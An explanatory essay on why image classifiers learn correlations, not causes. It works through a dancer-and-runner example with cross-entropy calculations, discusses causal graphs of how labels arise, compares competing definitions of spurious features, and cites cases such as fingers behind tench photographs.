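# Why image classifiers learn correlations rather than causes

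## The dancer and runner example, and how a network learns from labels

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a category, such as "cat" or "dog". Computers now recognise cats easily, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains, although no programmer ever worked out what defines a cat. They use neural networks, mathematical models that learn from millions or billions of examples instead of following hand-written rules. The builder supplies photographs labelled with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its answers mostly match.

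The method works very well, but its well-known weakness is that it pushes the network towards anything in the photographs that predicts the answer, whether or not it has much to do with the category. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that classify cows well but fail when a cow is on a beach. Grass is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training images but stops doing so when the setting changes. A core feature, such as the animal's shape, belongs to the thing itself and continues to predict the label elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious features, does well on ordinary tests and fails outside them. The problem has persisted, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes reliance on backgrounds as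 a well-known tendency of networks trained in the standard way.

Suppose someone collects photographs of people, half of them dancers and half runners, and labels each one "dancer" or "runner". Most of the dancers have their arms up, and most of the runners do not. A network trains on part of the collection and then sorts the rest with high accuracy. That accuracy doesn't show whether the network has learned a good deal about what dancing looks like or only that raised arms go with the label "dancer".

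Raised arms and dancing are correlated in this collection, meaning they occur together more often than they would by chance. Causation is a stronger relation because it requires that changing one thing from outside changes the other. Telling a runner to raise her arms during a race does not make her a dancer, and neither does building a stage beside the track.

A real correlation can still be a bad guide to causes. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of severe complications. Asthma actually raises that risk, but the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that few of them got worse. Anyone who took the correlation as a reason to give asthma patients less care would have removed the treatment that produced it.

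### From labelled photographs to a trained network

The dancer and runner photographs form a labelled dataset, and learning from such a dataset is called supervised learning. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?* (2024) describes the steps. A digital photograph is a list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network is a mathematical function that turns those numbers into other numbers, which the engineer reads as a label. It does this through several layers of simple calculations, each working on the results of the layer before.

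The function's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine what it computes by setting how much each intermediate result counts. *The Fundamental Equations of Deep Learning* (McAllester, 2020) gives the example of VGG, an image network from 2014 with 138 million parameters.

A feature is a property of the image that the network computes and uses to reach its answer, such as an edge, a patch of texture, the position of an arm, or the colour of the background. The engineer chooses the general form of the function, and the network learns the features during training. This is much of the method's appeal, since people do not have to specify which details matter. It also means that the network can learn to use the presence of a stage to identify dancing.

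Training starts from parameters that produce poor answers. A second function, the loss, measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the training photographs until, according to Plus' *Machine learning and neural networks*, the parameters return correct answers with high probability. Gradient descent uses only the photographs, the labels and the loss.

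A network with millions of parameters might simply memorise its training photographs. Engineers therefore set some photographs aside at random before training and measure accuracy on them afterwards, which is called the held-out or in-distribution test. Because the split is random, the two sets are statistically similar. If 90% of the dancers in the training set have raised arms, so do about 90% of the dancers in the held-out set. A network that has only memorised its training photographs will do badly on the held-out ones, but a network that relies on raised arms will still do well.

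### What training minimises

Gradient descent cannot train a network directly on accuracy, the share of correct answers, because the count of wrong answers is not differentiable, according to machine learning notes from the University of Cambridge. A tiny change to one parameter usually changes no answers, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust the parameter. Engineers instead train on a smooth substitute and hope that accuracy improves too.

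The usual substitute is cross-entropy. The network outputs a probability for each label, and its loss on one photograph is

$$-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $y$ its correct label, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to that label. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.105 nats. At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes are very expensive.

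Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training photographs:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, calls it the standard paradigm for predictive learning and notes that it assumes the examples a model is later given come from the same distribution as the training examples.

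The network that would do best by this measure is easy to find on paper. Take all the photographs in the world of the collection that match some photograph $x$, and let $p$ be the share of them that carry the label "dancer". Let $q$ be the probability of "dancer" that the network outputs for $x$. The average loss on those photographs is

$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Its derivative is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero when $p(1-q) = q(1-p)$, and that happens only at $q = p$. The second derivative, $p/q^2 + (1-p)/(1-q)^2$, is positive everywhere, so this is the one minimum. A function under no restrictions can pick its output separately for every photograph, and can therefore reach the minimum for all of them at once. The best possible classifier is

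$$f^*(x) = P(\text{dancer} \mid x),$$

the conditional probability of the label given the image. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log probability is strictly proper scoring rule* carries out the same proof and extends it to any number of labels.

Painsky and Wornell, in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function*, call a loss "proper" when the true probability minimises its expected value. Cross-entropy and squared error are both proper, so replacing one with the other would not change the probability the network is trained to predict.

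Even the best classifier usually has some loss left over. *Cross entropy and KL divergence* explains that cross-entropy can't go below the entropy of the true distribution, which measures the uncertainty that remains about the label. If 5% of the photographs that match $x$ show runners, no function of $x$ can remove that uncertainty.

The formula for $f^*$ contains no term for causes. $P(\text{dancer} \mid x)$ is how often the label "dancer" accompanies the picture $x$ in the collection, whatever the reason. Dancers might appear on stage in the pictures because the photographer knew a theatre manager, or because the town bans dancing anywhere else. The optimal classifier is the same in both cases if the frequencies are the same.

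The result describes an ideal that real networks fall short of. Training uses only $n$ photographs, not the whole population. If no two photographs are identical, a function that memorises every label brings the training loss to zero without getting near $P(\text{dancer} \mid x)$ for new photographs. A given network can also compute only some functions, and gradient descent will reach only some of those. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* asserts that a model trained this way exploits all the correlations in its training data. That is true of the optimum if each feature adds some information, but a real network may well miss a few correlations.

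### The example in numbers

Suppose the collection holds 2,000 photographs, 1,000 of each label, and the network can detect only two cues. Arms are raised in 90% of the dancer photographs and 10% of the runner photographs. A stage is visible in 95% of the dancer photographs and 5% of the runner photographs. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, which means that among dancers, arms are raised equally often with or without a stage, and likewise among runners. The photographs then divide as follows.

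| Cues in the photograph | Dancers | Runners | Probability of "dancer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms raised, stage | 855 | 5 | 0.994 |
| Arms lowered, stage | 95 | 45 | 0.679 |
| Arms raised, no stage | 45 | 95 | 0.321 |
| Arms lowered, no stage | 5 | 855 | 0.006 |

The last column is the optimal output from the previous section: 855 out of 860 gives 0.994, and 95 out of 140 gives 0.679.

A classifier that used only the arms would be right 90% of the time, and one that used only the stage would be right 95% of the time. The best rule that uses both cues picks the more probable label in each row, which is "dancer" in both rows with a stage and "runner" in both rows without one. When the cues conflict, this rule follows the stage because it is the more reliable cue. The rule therefore gives the same answers as the stage-only rule and is also right 95% of the time, so using the arms as well as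 the stage does not improve accuracy.

The arms lower the loss substantially. A network with no cues can only output 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats. The arms alone reduce the minimum loss to 0.325, and the stage alone reduces it to 0.199. With both cues the minimum is 0.119, about 40% lower than with the stage alone.

Using both cues lowers the loss by making the network's probabilities more accurate. A stage-only network gives a 0.95 probability of a dancer to every photograph with a stage. That is too low when the arms are also up, since the true figure is 0.994, and much too high when the arms are down, since 45 of those 140 photographs show runners. Correcting the first error lowers the average loss over the whole collection by 0.028 nats, and correcting the second lowers it by 0.052. Neither correction changes which label the network chooses, but gradient descent reduces the loss,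 not the number of wrong labels, so training favours a network that uses both cues.

The arithmetic is simpler in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. With equal classes, raised arms contribute $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in favour of "dancer" and a stage contributes $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Lowered arms or a missing stage contribute the same amounts with a minus sign. When the cues are independent given the label, the best classifier adds these contributions. When both cues favour "dancer", the sum is 5.14, which corresponds to a probability of 0.994. With a stage and lowered arms, the sum is 0.75 and the probability of "dancer" is 0.679. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a study of when spurious features can be useful, discusses adding log odds in this way to combine the predictions from stable and unstable features.

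The weight of a cue in this sum depends only on how well the cue predicts the label. *Complexity Matters* (2024) proves this for a single cue. If a network has access only to a spurious feature that agrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, its optimal output has size $\ln(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$. For $\lambda = 0.95$ this is 2.94, the same value as for the stage. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), the features are graded quantities rather than present or absent, and each is normally distributed around a different average for each class. The best linear rule in that setting weights both the core feature and the spurious feature in proportion to how far each separates the two classes.

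A cue gets no weight when it is equally common under both labels. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) derives this for a model that learns two tasks together, each with its own factor. The optimal classifier for one task also uses the other task's factor unless the two tasks' labels agree exactly half the time, as they would by chance.

The 0.08-nat saving from the second cue depends on the assumption that the stage and raised arms are independent given the label. Suppose instead that arms are up in about 94% of all photographs with a stage and about 6% of those without one, for dancers and runners alike. Raised arms still appear in 90% of the dancer photographs and 10% of the runner photographs, but they add no information about the label once the network has used the stage, so the minimum loss stays at 0.199. Real photographs probably lie between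 these two cases, since people who perform on a stage may well raise their arms more than people who practise in a studio. The saving would then be smaller than 0.08 nats, though still above zero.

A more serious objection is that real photographs contain far more than two cues, and some core feature, such as the whole configuration of the body, may determine the label in every case. The conditional probability would then always be 0 or 1, and a network that computed this feature perfectly could ignore both the arms and the stage without predicting any worse. The optimum alone therefore does not force a network to use spurious features when the core features determine the label. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that choose between algorithms, excludes this case by defining a spurious feature as one that carries information about the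 target that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no information about the target after deployment.

Two points count against the objection. First, a still photograph often doesn't settle which activity it shows, since a leap frozen in mid-air could belong to a dancer or a hurdler. Second, according to theoretical work that *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reviews, networks trained with cross-entropy fit spurious features even when a core feature predicts the label perfectly. That work traces the effect to the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find among those that fit the data, not to the minimum of the loss.

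### What a held-out score can and cannot detect

The closest published match to the dancer and runner example is a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They trained a small network, with three fully connected layers, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), and one on location.

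The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers varied location independently of category, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using location. Nothing in the training pictures singles out shape, which most people would call the intended rule. The researchers point out that testing on held-out pictures of the same kind can't distinguish the three rules either, because all three classify those pictures correctly.

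The result depends on the network. According to the researchers, a convolutional network, which applies the same calculation at every position in an image, could not have used location as a shortcut. It could still have used the pixel count. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account of the same work, makes the general point that the data, architecture, optimiser and loss all narrow down the possible solutions but often leave more than one.

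In *Why Do Our Models Learn?*, a lecture at MIT, Madry (2020) gives an even simpler example, a set of dog and cat photographs in which the top left pixel is coloured orange in every dog photograph and blue in every cat photograph. A rule that checks only this pixel classifies the whole training set correctly, and Madry expects a network trained on the set to use the pixel to classify new photographs too. He calls current models "correlation extractors", and attributes both their power and many of their failures to extracting correlations.

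Cues like this pixel also occur in data without anyone planting them. In ImageNet, a large and widely used collection of labelled photographs, bow ties appear more often on cats than on dogs, and according to Madry, adding a bow tie to a picture makes "cat" a more likely answer. He gives similar examples from medicine. Doctors often lay a ruler next to a suspicious patch of skin before photographing it, while people taking such pictures at home usually don't, so for one skin app the ruler became a predictor of malignancy. In a collection of chest X-rays, many of the tuberculosis cases came from poorer countries with older machines, so the type of machine came to predict the disease. In both cases the cue predicts just as well on held-out images from the same source, so using it improves the network's test score.

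In the dancer and runner example, held-out accuracy is 95% both for a network that uses only the stage and for one that combines the stage with the arms. It would also be 95% for a network that recognised dancing itself but misclassified one photograph in twenty. Held-out loss is somewhat more sensitive, since it is 0.199 for the stage-only network and 0.119 for the two-cue network. But loss measures only how well the cues predict the label, so it ranks the network with two dubious cues above the network with one.

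The average also hides which photographs are misclassified. A rule that relies on the stage misclassifies all 50 dancers without a stage and all 50 runners with one, and classifies every other photograph correctly. Those 100 photographs make up 5% of the collection and about 5% of any held-out set drawn from it at random.

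## Which features of a photograph are causes, effects or companions of its label

A network that identifies dancers by the stage behind them will misclassify dancers in a studio. Most people would say the stage was the wrong feature to use, but they would be relying on knowledge of how such photographs come about, which is not in the pixels or the labels.

A causal graph shows which variables affect which others. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that intervening on A, by setting its value from outside, would change B.

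### How a labelled photograph comes about

In the dancer and runner collection, dancing or running moves the body, so an arrow goes from activity to pose. The pose, surroundings and light determine the image. An annotator looks at the image and labels it "dancer" or "runner", so another arrow goes from image to label.

The venue is harder to classify. Usually somebody planned a performance or a race, which is why both the activity and the stage or track appear in the photograph. The plan is then a common cause of both, so they correlate. The venue probably also influences the activity, since people are more likely to dance where there is a floor and music.

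The photographer's choice of moments also affects how often a feature appears with a label. Suppose dancers have their arms up half the time, and a photographer is nine times as likely to press the shutter when their arms are up. Then 90% of her dancer photographs show raised arms, while a camera on a timer in the same theatre would record 50%. The 90% in the earlier example could therefore result from how dancers move, which moments photographers choose, or both.

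The pose is an effect of the activity, while the stage is mostly a companion, which means it appears alongside the activity because the two share a cause or because of how someone chose the pictures. Causes of the activity, such as a starting pistol, seldom appear in the photograph. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on bias in medical imaging, similarly divides an image into structures that the disease produces and features that carry information about which group the patient belongs to.

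### Predicting the activity or predicting the annotator

"The label" can refer to what the person in the photograph was doing or to what the annotator wrote. These usually agree, but the pose can change what the annotator writes without changing what the person was doing. For example, a runner who raises her arms is still a runner, yet editing the photograph so that her arms are up may well make an annotator write "dancer".

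Researchers have disagreed about whether an image classifier predicts a cause or an effect. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, which infers an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, which infers a cause from its effects. Its example of anticausal prediction is reading a handwritten digit. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the hand movement that produces the image, so the class causes the picture. A classifier that recognizes dancers would likewise infer the activity from the pose.

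*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the opposite view in a dialogue between two fictional students, Eric and Irma. Eric disagrees with Schölkopf's lecture on the digits. He thinks most supervised learning, including image classification, is causal, because the network predicts annotations that people produced by looking at the pixels. Irma points out that this doesn't apply when the image is an X-ray and the label comes from a biopsy of the same patient, since nobody derived the label from the image.

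The two views are compatible, since both describe a chain from the activity to the image to the written label. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents both views in roughly this way, with variables such as colour, light and angle producing the image and a human then annotating it. There is still dispute over whether a given dataset records the activity or the written label.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) offer a practical test: an image causes its annotation if digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. An edit might, however, change what a dermatologist writes after looking at the same photograph, so predicting the dermatologist's label of "suspicious" is causal. *Causality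 for Natural Language Processing* (2025) makes the same distinction for text. Predicting a writer's intent is anticausal if the writer stated it before writing, and causal if other people guessed it from the text.

By this test, a dancer dataset is anticausal if its labels come from the organisers' entry lists and causal if strangers labelled the photographs by looking at them. Some cases are mixed. Castro and colleagues mention radiology reports, which seem to be readings of an image but may also draw on blood tests the radiologist had seen. Labels are similarly mixed when an annotator can read the caption under a photograph. Castro and colleagues conclude that generally only someone who knows how the data were collected can tell which way the causation runs.

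### What follows from the direction

The practical consequences come from the assumption, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* states it, that the way a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. If dancing produces raised arms 90% of the time, it should do so whether dancers are common or rare.

Suppose we move the network from the original collection, where half the photographs show dancers, to an athletics club's archive, where only 10% do. Out of 1,000 photographs in the archive, 100 show dancers, 90 of them with raised arms. The other 900 show runners, and 10% of those, also 90, have raised arms. A person with raised arms is now a dancer 50% of the time instead of 90%. The probability of the activity given the pose has changed because dancers are rarer in the archive, even though the probability of the pose given the activity is the same.

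According to *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022), this is why an anticausal problem usually has no single predictor that is optimal in every setting. The class proportions can shift while the features keep their relation to the class. When the new proportions are known, Schölkopf and colleagues suggest modeling how the class produces the image and then applying Bayes' rule with those proportions. The earlier photographer example complicates this, because a club that uses a camera on a timer would also have changed how often a dancer's picture shows raised arms.

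If Eric is right, there seems to be less to worry about. Annotators read a given picture the same way whether the archive is full of runners or full of dancers, so the probability of the written label given the image does not change. Irma thinks this explains why ordinary training works so well.

However, that stability holds only for the whole image. If the annotators in the athletics club judge the whole body correctly, half of the people with raised arms will get the label "runner", as in the calculation above. A network that uses only the position of the arms will be wrong about them, even though the annotators haven't changed how they label. The dialogue also lists other ways for ordinary training to fail in the causal case, including new images unlike any in the training set, too few examples for the size of the network, and a network that can't represent the right function.

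Some evidence suggests that the direction of causation matters in practice. Semi-supervised learning adds unlabelled examples to the labelled ones, which gives extra information only about how common different inputs are. Under the assumption about mechanisms, this information is useless for predicting the label if the input causes the label, but it may help if the label causes the input. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against other researchers' published experiments. Among 26 classification datasets, one semi-supervised method gave no significant gain on the three causal ones but improved results on several of the anticausal or confounded ones. For regression, the extra data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016) and made little difference on nine causal ones (p = 0.65). Schölkopf's team sorted the datasets by their own judgement and the groups are small, so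 the pattern is suggestive at best.

### Three graphs that fit the same hundred photographs

Someone who doesn't know where the labels came from might try to work out the graph from the photographs. In a set of 100 photographs, arms and labels might be distributed as follows.

| | Labelled "dancer" | Labelled "runner" |
|---|---|---|
| Arms raised | 45 | 5 |
| Arms lowered | 5 | 45 |

At least three stories produce this table.

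In one scenario, a person's activity causes their pose. The labels come from entry lists, so they record what people were doing. Half of the people were dancing. Dancers raised their arms 90% of the time, and runners did so 10% of the time.

In another case, the pose caused the label. Half of the people had their arms up, for whatever reason, and a hurried annotator chose the labels by glancing at their arms. He wrote "dancer" on 90% of the pictures with raised arms and on 10% of the rest.

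In the remaining story, the venue is a common cause of the label and the pose. Half of the pictures come from a concert hall and half from a stadium. An assistant labelled everything in the concert hall folder "dancer" and everything in the stadium folder "runner" without opening the files. The photographer asked 90% of the people in the hall and 10% of those in the stadium to raise their arms.

Suppose someone makes every person raise their arms before the picture is taken. If activity causes pose, the entry lists don't change, and 50% of the labels are still "dancer". If pose causes the label, the annotator sees raised arms in every picture and writes "dancer" 90% of the time. If the venue causes both the pose and the label, the assistant still labels by folder, and 50% of the labels are again "dancer".

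Forcing the arms up therefore doesn't distinguish the activity story from the venue story, but intervening on the label's side does. In the entry-list story that means having everyone dance, and in the other two it means writing "dancer" on every picture.

| Graph | Force all arms up: share labelled "dancer" | Force the label to "dancer": share with raised arms |
|---|---|---|
| Activity causes pose | 50% | 90% |
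| Pose causes label | 90% | 50% |
| Common cause | 50% | 50% |

More photographs of the same kind would not help distinguish the three stories, because the four proportions would approach 45, 5, 5 and 45 percent in all of them. A network that minimises cross-entropy would output 0.9 for raised arms in each case and score the same on held-out pictures. The usual statistical method for inferring causal graphs tests whether two variables become independent once a third is held fixed, so, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, it cannot be used when there are only two variables.

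Measuring more variables can rule out some graphs. If someone had recorded the venue, we could easily see that every picture from the hall is labelled "dancer", whether the arms are up or down. A hurried annotator would not produce that pattern. But Schölkopf and colleagues caution that such tests typically leave more than one graph possible.

Assumptions about the form of the relationship can also identify which variable is the cause when the variables are continuous. One common assumption is that the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Let a cause $C$ and a noise term $N$ each be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the effect be $E = C + N$. For any value of the cause, the effect ranges over an interval of length 1. But the range of possible causes varies with the effect. If $E = 0.1$, the cause lies between 0 and 0.1, and if $E = 1$,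 it lies anywhere between 0 and 1. In the reverse direction, the noise would therefore depend on the effect, so the data fit the assumption in only one direction. This method fails when the relationship is linear and all the variables are normally distributed. It also fails on the table of arms and labels, because the table is symmetrical.

### Visual causes

For the written label there is a precise way to say which parts of a picture matter. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define the visual cause of a behaviour, such as an annotator's answer, in terms of what happens when someone changes the pixels and leaves the rest of the world alone. Two images $i$ and $j$ are in the same causal class if

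$$P(T \mid \text{man}(I=i)) = P(T \mid \text{man}(I=j)),$$

where $T$ is the behaviour and $\text{man}(I=i)$ means replacing whatever image was there with $i$. The visual cause is the variable that records which causal class an image belongs to. Any further information in the image that helps to predict $T$, without affecting it, goes into what the researchers call the spurious correlate.

In one example, two hidden coins determine the content of each image. One decides whether the image contains a black vertical bar, and the other whether it contains a black horizontal bar. The behaviour to be predicted is more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar, and also when the coin for the vertical bar came up "on". Both bars therefore predict the behaviour, and in this example they do so equally well. Drawing a horizontal bar into an image changes the probability of the behaviour, but drawing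 a vertical bar doesn't, because it leaves the coin as it was.

In the dancer example, if annotators judge only the body, painting out the stage doesn't change their answers. The stage is therefore not part of the visual cause, even though it goes with the label in 95% of the photographs. If painting the arms in a different position changes their answers, arm position is part of the cause. Its effect may depend on the rest of the picture, since few annotators would write "dancer" under a woman with raised arms if she also had a race number and a finishing tape across her chest.

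The definition applies to the annotator's answer but not to the activity, because it assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and is not itself shown in it. Chalupka and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the dancer's arms. A barometer predicts the weather very well, but moving its needle would not improve the weather. Seeing the needle may still be a visual cause of somebody's decision to pack an umbrella.

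Finding the visual cause takes experiments, though perhaps not many. The researchers prove that, apart from a negligible set of exceptions, images that predict the behaviour equally well also affect it equally, so in principle one experiment per group of such images is enough. They also trained a network to make small edits that should switch the behaviour on or off. For the bars, nearly 40% of the edits failed at first, but only about 6% failed after twenty rounds of adding the results to the training set. They repeated this with handwritten digits, using paid annotators' judgements of the edited digits as the experiment.

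### A test of whether object features are effects

In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) looked for causal direction in ordinary photographs without intervening. They define causation between kinds of object by what would happen if one were removed. Removing a bridge would also remove the car on it, but removing the car would leave the bridge, so the bridge causes the car's presence. By the same standard, a car causes its wheels, and asphalt is one of the causes of a car. The researchers expected features that belong to an object to be mostly effects of its presence ("anticausal"). They expected features of the surroundings to have little or no link with either causal direction, since a car's surroundings include both the asphalt that helps to bring it there and the shadow it casts.

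No photograph collection records which features are causes, so the researchers first trained a network to judge from the shape of a scatterplot which of two variables causes the other. To make training scatterplots with known answers, they used a computer to draw values for a cause, pass them through a random smooth curve and add noise to produce the effect. On a standard set of one hundred real cause-and-effect pairs, the network chose the correct direction 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the best earlier method.

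The researchers then used 99,309 photographs and 20 categories of object, such as dogs, buses and sofas. For each photograph, an image network computed 512 feature scores, and another computed a score for each category. The researchers plotted every feature against every category and passed each plot to the direction network. For each category, they kept the 1% of features that looked most like causes and the 1% that looked most like effects. To find out whether a feature belonged to the object or its surroundings, they blacked out one or the other and measured how much the feature's score changed.

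In all 20 categories, the features that looked like effects depended more on the object than the features that looked like causes did. If each category were a coin toss, the probability of this result would be about one in a million. With the top 20% of features instead of the top 1%, the pattern held in 16 of the 20 categories. Features of the surroundings showed no consistent pattern. The difference between effects and causes did not appear when ordinary correlation coefficients replaced the direction network, which suggests that it reflects something other than the strength of the association.

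The one-in-a-million figure overstates the strength of the result. It assumes that the 20 categories are independent trials, but they share the same image features and the same direction network, and each category's result rests on only about five features (1% of 512). The direction network also gets a fifth of real pairs wrong. In a preliminary run on pairs of objects, one of the strongest relationships it found was "television causes sofa", although most sofas would surely still be there if the television were removed. Still, the main result agrees with the graph of the dancer photographs, which suggests that the features people regard as belonging to a thing are often its effects. The experiment covered only objects, so applying its result to activities and poses relies on analogy.

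### What counts as spurious

If a good feature can be an effect, "spurious" can't simply mean "not a cause". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to see how they used the word. About 44% used it for correlations that fail to generalise, 36% for correlations irrelevant to the task, 28% for harmful ones and 18% for ones a human would not use, with some papers counted in more than one category. Only 4% relied on a causal definition.

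The causal definition is the traditional one in statistics. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a spurious correlation as one that arises by coincidence or because an external variable confounds the two correlated variables. By this definition, the stage is a spurious feature. Raised arms do not clearly fit the definition, because they correlate with dancing as an effect of it. If a feature counts as causal only when changing it changes the target, raised arms are spurious for predicting the activity but not for predicting the label an annotator writes.

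A correlation that is spurious in this sense can still be useful. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove this for data like the training data in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. Bell and Wang give a stronger example, in which the correlation still holds in a different setting. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so moonlight predicts the tidal range without influencing it, and there is no reason to expect the correlation to stop.

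Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Whether limb position is spurious then depends on which photographs the network will have to classify. Raised arms would probably remain a good cue in photographs of another ballet company. They would be a poor cue for Irish step dancers, who traditionally keep their arms at their sides, or for runners at a finishing line. Bell and Wang object that researchers seldom specify which settings a correlation must hold in, and that no correlation holds in all of them.

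One of Arjovsky and colleagues' own examples shows how an effect can be a good cue in some settings and a terrible one in others. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1,$$

where $X_1$ itself has variance $\sigma^2$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ has a coefficient of 1, whatever $\sigma^2$ is. The best prediction from the effect $X_2$ has a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$, which is 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.98 when $\sigma^2 = 20$. So far the effect is nearly as stable as the cause. But if someone sets $X_2$ to a million by hand, the prediction from $X_2$ is off by about a million, while the prediction from $X_1$ is unaffected. Dancers' arms behave in a similar way. They are informative until a choreographer, a photographer or a finishing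 line takes control of them.

The remaining definitions depend on what somebody wanted. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. By this definition, limb position is spurious if the analyst thinks it shouldn't matter. Methods used in practice tend to build in a judgment about what should matter. *SpurLens* (2025), a system that looks for spurious cues in models that handle both images and text, has a language model list objects that often appear alongside a class, then keeps only those that can exist without the class and are not part of it. It would keep a stage but never consider a dancer's arms, because they are part of the dancer.

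A better causal graph would not remove the need for an analyst's judgment. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which audits models that judge the quality of written work, argues that no statistic from a single observational dataset can determine which path produced an association. It adds that even a complete causal graph would only list the paths. Whether a given path is a legitimate basis for the label depends on what the label is supposed to measure.

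*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) replaces the yes-or-no question with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. The paper defines a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency.

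The hundred photographs are consistent with a spuriousness of either 0.11 or 1 for raised arms, depending on the graph. Of the 50 pictures with lowered arms, 45 are labeled "runner" and 5 "dancer". If pose causes label, forcing all the arms up would make 45 of those 50 labels "dancer". If raising the arms also never turns a "dancer" label into "runner", then 40 of the 45 runner labels must have changed, so the probability of sufficiency is 40/45, or 0.89, and the spuriousness is 0.11. In the other two graphs, raising the arms changes no labels, so the spuriousness is 1.

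Joshi and colleagues mainly argue that some features with low sufficiency are still necessary. Their example is the word "not", which can't determine by itself whether one sentence contradicts another, but which nobody could ignore and still answer correctly. Limb position may well be like this for an annotator. Raised arms alone don't settle whether someone is dancing, but an annotator who ignored the limbs would have little left to go on. If so, a network can reasonably use the arms, as long as it also uses the legs, the torso and the rest of the scene.

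Correlation also doesn't reliably show which features an annotator responds to. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a simple model of language to show that a feature can correlate with a label even if changing the feature would not change the label, and that changing a feature can change a label it doesn't correlate with. The second case could arise among the photographs if raised arms made annotators more likely to choose "dancer" but appeared mostly at finishing lines, which made them more likely to choose "runner". The two influences could cancel out, leaving raised arms uncorrelated with the label.

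### The fish and the fingers

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found a clear example of a companion cue. They built a network that scores small patches of an image separately for each class and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches are. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among its top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet test images. Because the network averages the patch scores, one can see exactly which patches produced an answer. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, the network often relied on patches showing fingers in front of a greenish background. Most tench photographs in the collection show an angler holding up the fish.

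AI Weirdness' *When data is messy* (2020) explains that the network treated the fingers as part of the fish because it had no context for what a tench is. Nothing in the training data would have corrected this, since the label applies to the whole photograph and doesn't mark which part is the fish.

When an angler photographs a caught tench, the fish, the hand and the riverbank appear together because of the catch, so the fingers are a companion of the label. The hand does not cause the tench to be there, and an annotator who knows fish would still write "tench" if the hand were cropped out. By Lopez-Paz and colleagues' removal standard, the fingers also look partly like an effect, since an angler without a fish has no reason to pose this way. But the same hands would appear around a carp, and a tench in a pond has no hands around it, so the cue is unstable whether the fingers count as a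 companion or an effect.

A network restricted to small patches might be unusually prone to relying on companion cues. But when Brendel and Bethge covered the patches that mattered most to such a network, standard networks also lost confidence in their answers, though this was a general comparison and didn't test the fingers specifically. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence about companion cues in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They searched ImageNet for harmful spurious features and found that such a feature could trigger the prediction of a class without the object present.

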